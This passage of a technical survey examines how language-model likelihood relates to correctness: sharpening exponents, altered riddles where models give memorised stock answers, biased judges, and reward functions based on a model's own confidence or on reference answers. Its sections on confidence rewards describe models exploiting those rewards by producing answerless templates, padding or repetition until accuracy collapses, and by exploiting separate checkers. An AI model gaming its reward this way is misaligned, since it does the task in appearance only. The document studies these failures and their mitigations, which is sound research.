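| Correct responses | Correct | Helps at first and in the end, though it may hurt in between |
| Correct responses | Wrong | Helps at first, then hurts |
| Wrong responses | Correct | Hurts at first, then helps |
| Wrong responses | Wrong | Hurts at first and in the end |

The best exponent therefore varies by question. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 questions. The best value for one question was 16, while all responses to another were already correct at 2. The best single value was 2, which on average fell 13 percentage points short of using the best value for each question. The usual value of 4 fell 17 points short.

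One reason is that the exponent's effect depends on the gap between log-likelihoods. With α = 4, the likelier of two responses becomes only 1.8 times more dominant than before if their log-likelihoods differ by 0.2, but about 400 times more dominant if they differ by 2. To address this, Yang and colleagues replaced log-likelihoods with ranks and limited the advantage of the top responses. Their method removed the large losses but beat an equal vote in only five of the nine cases.

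The evidence favours moderately sharpening a post-trained model when the user wants one response to a mathematics problem that the model can often solve. Sharpening is risky if several responses will go into a vote. Base models also need some control over length.

To test the main condition, developers can sample several responses to each question with a known answer and check whether the correct responses have higher likelihood than the wrong ones for the same question. An average over the whole benchmark isn't a reliable test, because easy questions alone can produce a positive correlation between likelihood and correctness.

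When the correct answers aren't known, Xiao and colleagues use agreement between responses instead. If the answers that many responses share are also the more likely ones, their method raises the exponent α, and otherwise it lowers it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's fixed exponent. But the method also ends with a majority vote, and voting alone scored 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' test of the same model. Adapting the exponent therefore probably accounts for less than half of the 6.6-point gain. And when most of a model's responses share the same mistake, the method counts that mistake as correct and may sharpen the model towards it.

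## When do models find a conventional wrong answer more likely than the right one?

A wrong answer can have a higher likelihood than the right one because people write it more often. This helps explain why Zenn and Geiping found that likelihood is a poor guide to which of several responses to the same prompt is correct.

### How a common answer outscores the right one

An old riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse's name is Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the final day to Monday. The puzzle is gone because Monday is three days after Friday, but a model may still answer that the horse's name is Friday.

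Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(answer | question) = P(question | answer) × P(answer) / P(question)

P(answer) is how common the answer is in general, and P(question | answer) is how well the question fits it. P(question) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose the horse answer is 100 times as common as the counting-days answer, the altered question fits the counting-days answer 20 times as well, and there are no other answers.

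| | "The horse's name is Friday" | "Monday is three days later" |
|---|---|---|
| How common the answer is | 100 | 1 |
| How well the question fits it | 1 | 20 |
| Product | 100 | 20 |
| Probability | 83% | 17% |

The model gives the wrong answer a higher probability even though the question fits the right answer better. If the question fitted the right answer 1,000 times as well as the wrong one, the right answer would have a probability of 91%, even though it would still be the rarer text.

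In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this argument to predict errors even in tasks with only one correct output, such as decoding a cipher. A perfect model would give every wrong output a fit of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common each one was. Real models estimate the fit imperfectly, so some wrong outputs get a fit above zero, and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their errors should look as if they did.

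If most people who write about a question repeat the same myth, even a model that predicts their writing perfectly will give the myth a higher probability than the right answer. Such a myth is called an imitative falsehood. Better prediction fixes the cowboy problem but not imitative falsehoods.

### When the right output is unlikely text

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second, less probable set by swapping in unexpected words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a third, even less probable set by shuffling the words in the second. The decoding procedure is the same for all three sets, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly and only 13% of the least probable. When reversing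 a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

Some of the errors were fluent sentences. When the letters were shifted by 12 places, which is much rarer online than 13, GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, though the rare versions sometimes took more reasoning tokens. For example, it made acronyms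 from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but used far more tokens.

GPT-5 shows a similar pattern. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used more tokens on short programs in an unexpected form than on the same kind of program in the standard form. Its accuracy on the unexpected form stayed lower even when it was allowed more tokens. This is only indirect evidence about answer frequency, because the experiment changed the form of the question and not how common the answer was.

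### Popular misconceptions

The standard test of imitative falsehoods is TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with lists of correct and incorrect answers. *CHORD* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method for detecting false statements, counts a response as truthful if it agrees with a correct answer and matches none of the incorrect ones. The list of incorrect answers matters because a fluent, common answer may be false.

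Changing a question's format can remove the difficulty. *TriEval* (2026) gives a multiple-choice example that asks whether, in 2012, the physics laboratory CERN discovered the Higgs boson, launched the first satellite, invented the World Wide Web or achieved nuclear fusion. Two small open models correctly chose the Higgs boson. But that is also the answer people most often connect with CERN and 2012, so the question can't be used to test whether a model ranks common answers above true ones.

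TruthfulQA is also a weak test of current models because its questions and answers have been public since 2021. A model trained on them may score well because the correct answers are familiar text. Altered puzzles largely avoid this problem because their right answers are new.

### Famous puzzles with a different answer

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) turned 97 well-known puzzles into trivial questions by making small edits. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, they can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

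Fascendini and colleagues did the same with 30 riddles. They asked nine models each question ten times, with reasoning modes switched off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models in the two studies.

| Model | Test | Reasons before answering | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 puzzles | No | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97 puzzles | Yes | 87.6 | 59.8 |
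| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 puzzles | Yes | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 97 puzzles | Yes | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 riddles | No | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 riddles | No | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 riddles | No | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 riddles | No | 97.8 | 91.1 |

Every model did worse on the easier questions. Other researchers found the same with different material. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 logic puzzles. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports losses of more than 50% on altered Chinese problems. Neither extra instructions nor worked examples restored performance.

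To check whether the models were unable to solve the easy versions, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with the same logic but a new setting, such as replacing the chameleons with football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, so resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%. The best reasoning models improved much less, with DeepSeek R1 rising from 67% to 73% and o3 from 75% to 80%, a difference of three or four puzzles each. On these 64 puzzles, o3 also did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals.

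Fascendini and colleagues found more direct evidence that memory was responsible. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern if familiarity makes the stock answer more probable regardless of the question. But familiarity doesn't make the error inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet scored 61 points apart on the altered versions.

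People showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. This comparison is limited because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no stock answer to recall.

Likelihood is a poor measure of correctness on these questions because it ranks the wrong answer first, even if that answer is a reasonable guess for a chatbot to make. Nearly every question phrased like a riddle does have a trick, and someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday and leave on Monday may have mistyped the riddle.

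### Measuring the two probabilities

The puzzle studies recorded only what models wrote. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures how probable each answer was. In its main question, a car needs cleaning, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the model has to choose between walking and driving. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The score is log p(walk) − log p(drive), taken immediately after the question, before the models could reason.

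Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, which makes "walk" between nine and a million times as likely as "drive". Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

The experiment also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each model, the car wash lowered the score for walking by roughly the same amount at every distance, and that amount ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. The models therefore took into account that the car had to come too. But their preference still depended on distance, and at short distances the reduction was usually too small to overcome the preference for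 walking. This resembles the cowboy example, in which the evidence favours the right answer but doesn't outweigh how common the other one is.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) offers a different explanation, that the explicit distance draws attention away from an unstated requirement. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a short distance is also the reason people usually advise walking.

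### Evaluators can prefer the familiar answer too

Using a second model to check the answers doesn't necessarily help. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which a model judge prefers a response that states a well-known fact or idiom to one that does what the user asked. If someone asks for a new ending to "The early bird catches", a judge with this bias would prefer "the worm" to a new one.

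Park and colleagues tested for familiar knowledge bias with 12 pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-3.5 chose the better response 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while GPT-4o got 23 of 24 right. General training against bias didn't reliably help. They trained one reward model on examples in which the attractive response contained a serious error. This raised its average score across six biases but lowered its score on familiar knowledge from 11 correct pairs to 7. These results show that some judges have the bias, but 12 pairs give little idea of how common it is.

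There is much more data on images. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests the automatic metrics that developers use to check whether a generated image matches its prompt. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond and specifies a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The incorrect image shows a cat, a more typical animal, but doesn't match the prompt's description of the branch. A metric passes if it gives the correct image the higher score.

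On 900 such pairs, the majority of human raters chose the correct image 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the subject. CLIPScore, a widely used measure of how well an image matches a text, scored the correct image higher only 25% to 32% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so CLIPScore systematically gave higher scores to the typical but wrong image. GPT-5 favored the correct image 51% to 56% of the time. That is poor, but it isn't clear evidence of the same bias, because a judge that overlooked the branch and had no preference between animals would also score about 50%. Ties also counted as failures, which could have lowered GPT-5's score.

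The image results suggest that scorers trained on large collections of ordinary material can also learn to reward what is typical by means other than likelihood. They don't show that likelihood causes the bias, because these metrics don't compute the likelihood of a text.

### Do more capable models rank the right answer first?

Models often assign a higher likelihood to the right answer than to the conventional wrong one when the right answer is well documented or they can work it out reliably. GPT-4o's result on familiar knowledge and o1's on rare versions of common tasks both fit this. In terms of Bayes' rule, a more capable model is better at identifying which answer fits the question, so the right answer doesn't have to be as common to come out more likely.

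But a more capable model may also have memorized the conventional answer better. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of the original riddles than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about half as many of the altered ones as Haiku did. The preference for walking to the car wash also didn't shrink steadily as model size increased. When the training text mostly repeats a falsehood, predicting that text better doesn't correct the error. The correct answer will become more likely than the false one only if the data include enough corrections or later training favours it.

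Reasoning helps in a different way, by adding text between the question and the answer. The probability that matters is then P(answer | question, reasoning), and good reasoning can make the right answer likely even if it was very unlikely straight after the question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. With the bare question, the model never gave the right answer. When the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before deciding, it was right 85% of the time. Adding facts about the car and where it was parked, without that structure, raised accuracy only to 30%. This is only one question, but it shows why scoring bare answers by likelihood can rank them wrongly even when the model would answer correctly after reasoning.

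Conventional associations still mislead some models released in 2026. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) describes a problem whose best solution scores 23 out of 24 and whose close rival scores 22. Claude Sonnet 5 found the best solution in 92% of attempts when the wording was formal. When the problem used biological language that favoured the rival, the model never found the best solution and chose the rival 88% of the time. A general request to formalise the problem before solving it raised the success rate only to 8%. Neutral biological wording raised it to 69%, so most of the drop came from wording that made the wrong answer look natural. The effect was smaller on average in the GPT models tested, but GPT-5.5 still fell from 73% with formal wording to 13% with misleading wording.

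## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

When a model's own confidence is its only reward, its accuracy on mathematics problems usually rises for a few dozen training steps and then falls, sometimes to zero. Such rewards are attractive because they don't require correct answers, preference labels or a second model. But the reward is computed from the model being trained, so training can increase it by making the model more predictable.

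### Three confidence rewards

Researchers have mostly used three rewards of this kind, each averaged over the T tokens of a response. In the table, πₜ is the current model's next-token distribution at position t, yₜ is the token it wrote there, H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ) | Concentrating probability on few tokens |
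| Whole-response log-probability | (1/T) Σ log πₜ(yₜ) | Writing tokens that the model finds likely |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ) | Giving most of the vocabulary almost no probability |

The log-probability reward is the per-token log-likelihood, except that the scoring model changes during training. The other two rewards measure confidence, so they ignore which token the model chose.

Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mostly on tokens that the model would almost never write. An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect:

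| Next-token probabilities | Token entropy reward | Log-probability of a likeliest token | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 2.08 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | −0.70 | −0.69 | 3.57 |

In the first row, the model assigns a very high probability to one token, and in the second it splits the probability evenly between two. Self-certainty is still higher in the second row because the model assigns almost no probability to the other two tokens.

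The three rewards have similar effects in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, under simplifying assumptions, each lowers the model's entropy.

### The gains of 2025

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the reward instead of answer correctness. It reports that Intuitor matched ordinary GRPO on mathematics and sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduces RENT, which rewards low token entropy, and reports gains on mathematics and science tests across several model families. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in post-training.

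Later researchers reproduced large gains. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with self-certainty as the reward. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 1.7% to 72.9% in 40 steps. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the score to 74.9%. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, compared the two rewards on twelve mathematics and science tests, using each run's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

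| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.6 |

Researchers had good reasons to expect some gain. Answers that a model finds likely are more often correct, at least across different questions. In the RENT experiments, confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, where a model usually states its answer. Self-certainty had also shown promise for choosing among finished responses. When developers train on correct answers, those answers determine which responses gain probability, and entropy falls as accuracy rises. Lowering entropy directly therefore looked like a shortcut, although it doesn't use correct answers to guide the training.

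### Much of the early gain is formatting

A base model may solve a problem and still score zero because it doesn't put its answer in the required box. Zhang and colleagues separated problem-solving from formatting by sorting the answers Qwen2.5-3B gave to about 500 MATH500 problems while it was being trained with a confidence reward.

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer |
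|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

The score rose by 28 answers in the first 20 steps, but the number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was down to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, apparently because its totals for right and wrong answers were swapped.)

One example shows both the benefit and the damage of training with the token entropy reward. Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then kept checking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 training steps, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added up the x terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

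Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which tend to occur at points of high entropy. With self-certainty as the reward, the share of such words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps. Losing some of these words is useful because it stops endless checking, but they also introduce corrections.

### What happens after the peak

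A model that already follows instructions has less formatting to fix. Zhang and colleagues tracked MATH500 scores over 80 steps of training on self-certainty:

| Training step | Qwen2.5-3B, base | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 |

The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start. The mathematics model kept improving, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its extensive mathematical training. They also blended the weights of base and instruction-tuned models, and found that blends with higher initial entropy gained more. That fits their view that confidence rewards help only models that start out uncertain, but blending also changes how well a model follows instructions, so either difference could explain the result. Instruction-tuned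 models did improve in the RENT experiments, so the decline isn't universal.

Longer runs did much more damage. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 steps with each reward. Accuracy rose quickly under all three, then fell, first with token entropy, then with log-probability and last with self-certainty. Responses grew longer as accuracy fell. The models trained on token entropy and log-probability repeated themselves, while the one trained on self-certainty added new, unrelated questions to its answers. As in on-policy distillation, such padding can raise a response's average score.

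Joarder and colleagues instead saw their 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrink from about 990 tokens to about 100, while its entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08. Its GSM8K score dropped from 44.9% at step 140 to 22.4% at step 160, and was zero from step 200. By then, nearly every response followed a template that began with a promise of a systematic approach, gave a first step such as "Determine Carl's weight", repeated it and ended without an answer.

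The larger 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed, keeping roughly its original accuracy until step 80 and scoring zero from step 100. From step 120, the model solved none of the GSM8K problems even with eight attempts at each, and none of the MATH500 problems with sixteen. But the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base only declined from a peak of 76.0% to 61.5% after 200 steps, so the speed and depth of the collapse depend on the model.

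Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between training steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on the MATH test set fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose. In one example, a late version of a model rewarded for its own confidence had to list the divisors of 284. It wrote that 2 × 142 = 284 and checked its list several times, but still left out 142. Its self-certainty was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for an earlier version that answered correctly.

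### Why the reward feeds on itself

When a model is rewarded with its own log-probability, the reward for a given response changes as the model is updated, whereas a fixed scoring model would give that response the same score throughout training. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. Their log-probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92, a gap of 0.41. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the gap grows to 2.20. The leading answer's reward advantage therefore grows as the model becomes more confident in it, whether or not it is correct.

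The usual KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. With the total log-probability as the reward, training maximises the average of

log π − β (log π − log π_ref) = (1 − β) log π + β log π_ref.

For any penalty weight β between 0 and 1, the model maximises its score by always writing the response that is most likely under the reference model. With a fixed scorer, the same penalty would leave a sharpened distribution with some variety. Every other response is also a local optimum here, because a model that always writes it would lower its score by changing slightly. Training could therefore settle on almost any fixed text, including a template with no answer. Per-token averages are harder to analyse, but they also favour predictable text, and self-certainty has no upper limit.

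GRPO adds to the pressure towards predictable responses by dividing each response's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, so small differences in confidence can still produce large updates. When the reward is for correct answers, a group of all-correct responses produces no reward-driven update. But confidence scores are almost never equal, so a confidence reward keeps updating the model to favour slightly more predictable responses.

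Lu and colleagues give a small mathematical example of why accuracy can rise first. A model has three kinds of answer, and training moves probability towards the more confident ones:

| Stage | Wrong, least confident | Correct, more confident | Wrong, most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Highest accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Later | 2% | 25% | 73% |

At first the correct answer becomes more common because the model is more confident in it than in the common mistake. The confident mistake is too rare to have much effect until the common one has nearly disappeared. The confidence gaps between the three kinds of answer are fixed in this example, so accuracy would eventually fall even without the feedback loop.

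### Stopping early

Stopping training near the peak keeps most of the gain, but requires knowing where the peak is. Lu and colleagues used labelled validation problems to choose the best checkpoints. Without labels, the reward is little help in finding the peak, since Ghimire and colleagues found almost no correlation between average reward and accuracy over their 300 steps.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, which small datasets prevent. It presents test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer, as a safe application. It also reports that the step at which a model collapses can be used to predict how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning.

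### Adding a second signal

Joarder and colleagues rewarded the model for both self-certainty and agreement among its answers. The model wrote seven responses to each problem, and the agreement reward for each response was the share of readable answers that matched its own. They put the two rewards on the same scale and averaged them. They also added KL-Cov, which penalizes changes to the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. The table gives GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

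| Reward | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Self-certainty | 72.9 | 0.0 |
| Agreement | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 73.2 | 1.1 |
| Both, with KL-Cov | 73.0 | 64.9 |

Training lasted 340 steps, except in the run that rewarded only agreement, which lasted 280. That run failed because the model learned to write long responses that nearly all ended in the same answer. Combining agreement with self-certainty makes each exploit less effective, because a template without an answer gets no agreement reward and rambling text lowers self-certainty. KL-Cov was also necessary, though adding it to self-certainty alone only delayed the collapse.

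The full method did even better on the 7-billion-parameter model, reaching 91.5% after 240 steps, compared with 91.7% for training on correct answers. But each result comes from a single run, and the combined reward included a small bonus for putting the answer in a box, which also discourages empty templates. On the smaller model, the main benefit of the full method was that performance lasted longer. Its final score of 64.9% was still below the 72.9% that self-certainty alone reached at step 40.

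Agreement and confidence also come from the same model, so they can share its mistakes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Ghimire and colleagues therefore added a separate process reward model, which checks the steps of a solution. It distinguished correct from incorrect MATH500 answers much better than self-certainty did. Used as the only reward, it also failed, because the model being trained stopped boxing its answers. Adding self-certainty corrected this, and the model trained with both rewards scored about 34% higher than Intuitor on average across three mathematics tests.

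*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a separate checker without human labels, using a language model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. The model in training is therefore not rewarded for confidence alone, and it can't raise its score just by making its own next tokens more predictable. It still sometimes exploited the checker, though less often than it exploited one trained on human labels.

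### Using confidence selectively

Lu and colleagues keep self-certainty as the only source of reward but use it more cautiously. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and the method ignores any shorter than 550 tokens.
2. It sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and averages them in ten windows of 100 tokens, from the most certain to the least.
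3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows.
4. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. If all the rewards are equal, the model doesn't learn from that problem.

A few extremely confident passages can no longer earn a high reward for a response that is uncertain elsewhere. On the same twelve tests, the final checkpoints averaged 39.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 45.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and 26.2% for Llama. All three scored higher than the best Intuitor checkpoints, and the two Qwen models also scored higher than their counterparts trained on correct answers.

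Simpler changes did not work. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the two most confident responses in each group, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. When they randomly discarded 40% of the responses, accuracy ended at 15.1%. The 550-token minimum prevents short templates from being rewarded, but in another comparison, at the end of training, it recovered only about a quarter of the full method's advantage over Intuitor.

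The responses the full method selects are only slightly better than average. Late in training, 73.3% of those it kept were correct, compared with 71.1% of all responses. The main runs lasted only 115 steps. In Joarder and colleagues' experiments, the combined reward without KL-Cov showed no sign of trouble at that point but collapsed after step 240.

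## Does scoring a known good answer avoid the bias?

Scoring a known good answer avoids the feedback loop that ruins confidence rewards, because the answer comes from a dataset rather than the model. Some bias remains because the reward still depends on one particular wording, and in a long answer most of the score can come from words that carry little information.

### How the reward works

The model writes its reasoning z, and its reward is the probability of the dataset's reference answer a* given z. This works for questions in law or chemistry, where automatic checkers are rare.

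In their survey of reward sources, Yang and colleagues separate rewards that depend on a reference from those based on a model's own certainty. A model can't earn a reference-based reward just by writing predictable reasoning. *RLPR* reports that, among responses to the same prompt, its reward had an average correlation of only −0.06 with length and 0.06 with entropy.

In most versions, the model being trained also does the scoring, so it can still raise its reward by learning to predict a* regardless of the reasoning it has just written. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reasoning that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. Some methods would still train the model to write 6 after that reasoning. The paper's method, VeriFree, weights this part of the update by the probability of a*, so bad reasoning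 has little effect.

### Five versions of the score

Let P be the probability of the whole reference answer after the reasoning, pₜ the probability of its t-th token, and T its number of tokens.

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | P |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | (1/T) Σ pₜ |
| Log-probability | log P = Σ log pₜ |
| JEPO | log [(P₁ + … + Pₙ)/n], over n attempts at reasoning |
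| NOVER | Rank by exp[−log P / (T × N)], lowest first, where N = 1 + log(length of z) |

VeriFree's reward is the probability the model gives the reference answer. If only one string counts as correct, this equals the average reward from checking sampled answers, but with less noise. When the probability is 30%, ordinary training gives a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. VeriFree raised the base version of Qwen3-8B from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate verifier model.

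Zhou, Liu and colleagues kept only training answers of fewer than seven tokens. To see why length matters, suppose each token of the reference has a probability of 0.6 after good reasoning and 0.5 after poor reasoning.

| Reward | 3 tokens, good | 3 tokens, poor | 300 tokens, good | 300 tokens, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.22 | 0.13 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ |
| Log-probability | −1.5 | −2.1 | −153 | −208 |
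| Average token probability | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

For the long answer, both probabilities are so close to zero that the model learns almost nothing from the difference between them, even though their logarithms are 55 apart.

*RLPR* averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. This also avoids the problem, and a synonym changes the score less. If the first of three tokens goes from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. When *RLPR* used the likelihood of the whole answer instead, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the model scored before any training.

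**JEPO.** In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) average the reference answer's probability over several attempts before taking the logarithm. Suppose one attempt gives the reference a probability of 80% and another 0.02%. The model would give the reference answer about 40% of the time, and JEPO's score is the logarithm of that, −0.9. Averaging the two logarithms instead would give −4.4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.3%. One failed attempt therefore lowers the score less under JEPO.

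*NOVER* (2025) ranks the responses to a prompt by an adjusted perplexity of the reference answer. For tasks with objectively correct answers, only the top-ranked response gets the reward from this ranking. The adjustment grows with the length of the reasoning, so longer reasoning scores better even when the reference is equally likely. A second reward counteracts this by favouring responses that are both shorter and better than others in the group. In runs without the full set of safeguards, the reasoning sometimes grew into long, garbled text and sometimes shrank to little more than a keyword.

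### Which version works best?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared all of these rewards except NOVER on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Two of their four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), had short answers that a program can check. The other two had mostly long answers. These were mathematical proofs from NuminaMath and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses.

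They also tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the reference answers without reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the short-answer datasets. Each cell gives the result for greedy search first, then for sampling at temperature 1.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
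| Reward for correct answers | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

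With greedy search, all the rewards did about equally well. With sampling, the log-probability reward did up to 13 points worse than the reward for correct answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the log-probability reward leads to smoother predictions, which a small calculation supports. Suppose that, from what a model can work out, the answer has a 60% chance of being 12 and a 40% chance of being 15. The average probability reward is highest if the model always answers 12, while the average log-probability reward is highest if it gives 12 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%. Greedy search picks 12 in both cases and is right 60% of the time, but sampling from the second model is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

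So unlike probability rewards, log-probability rewards don't push a model to sharpen its answers. As a result, the model is less accurate when sampling but also less confident when it is wrong. After training on log-probability, the perplexity of the reference answers was 1.6 to 2.3, slightly better than the 2.0 to 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 5.9 to 15.3 after training on probability and 8.3 to 34.9 after training on correct answers.

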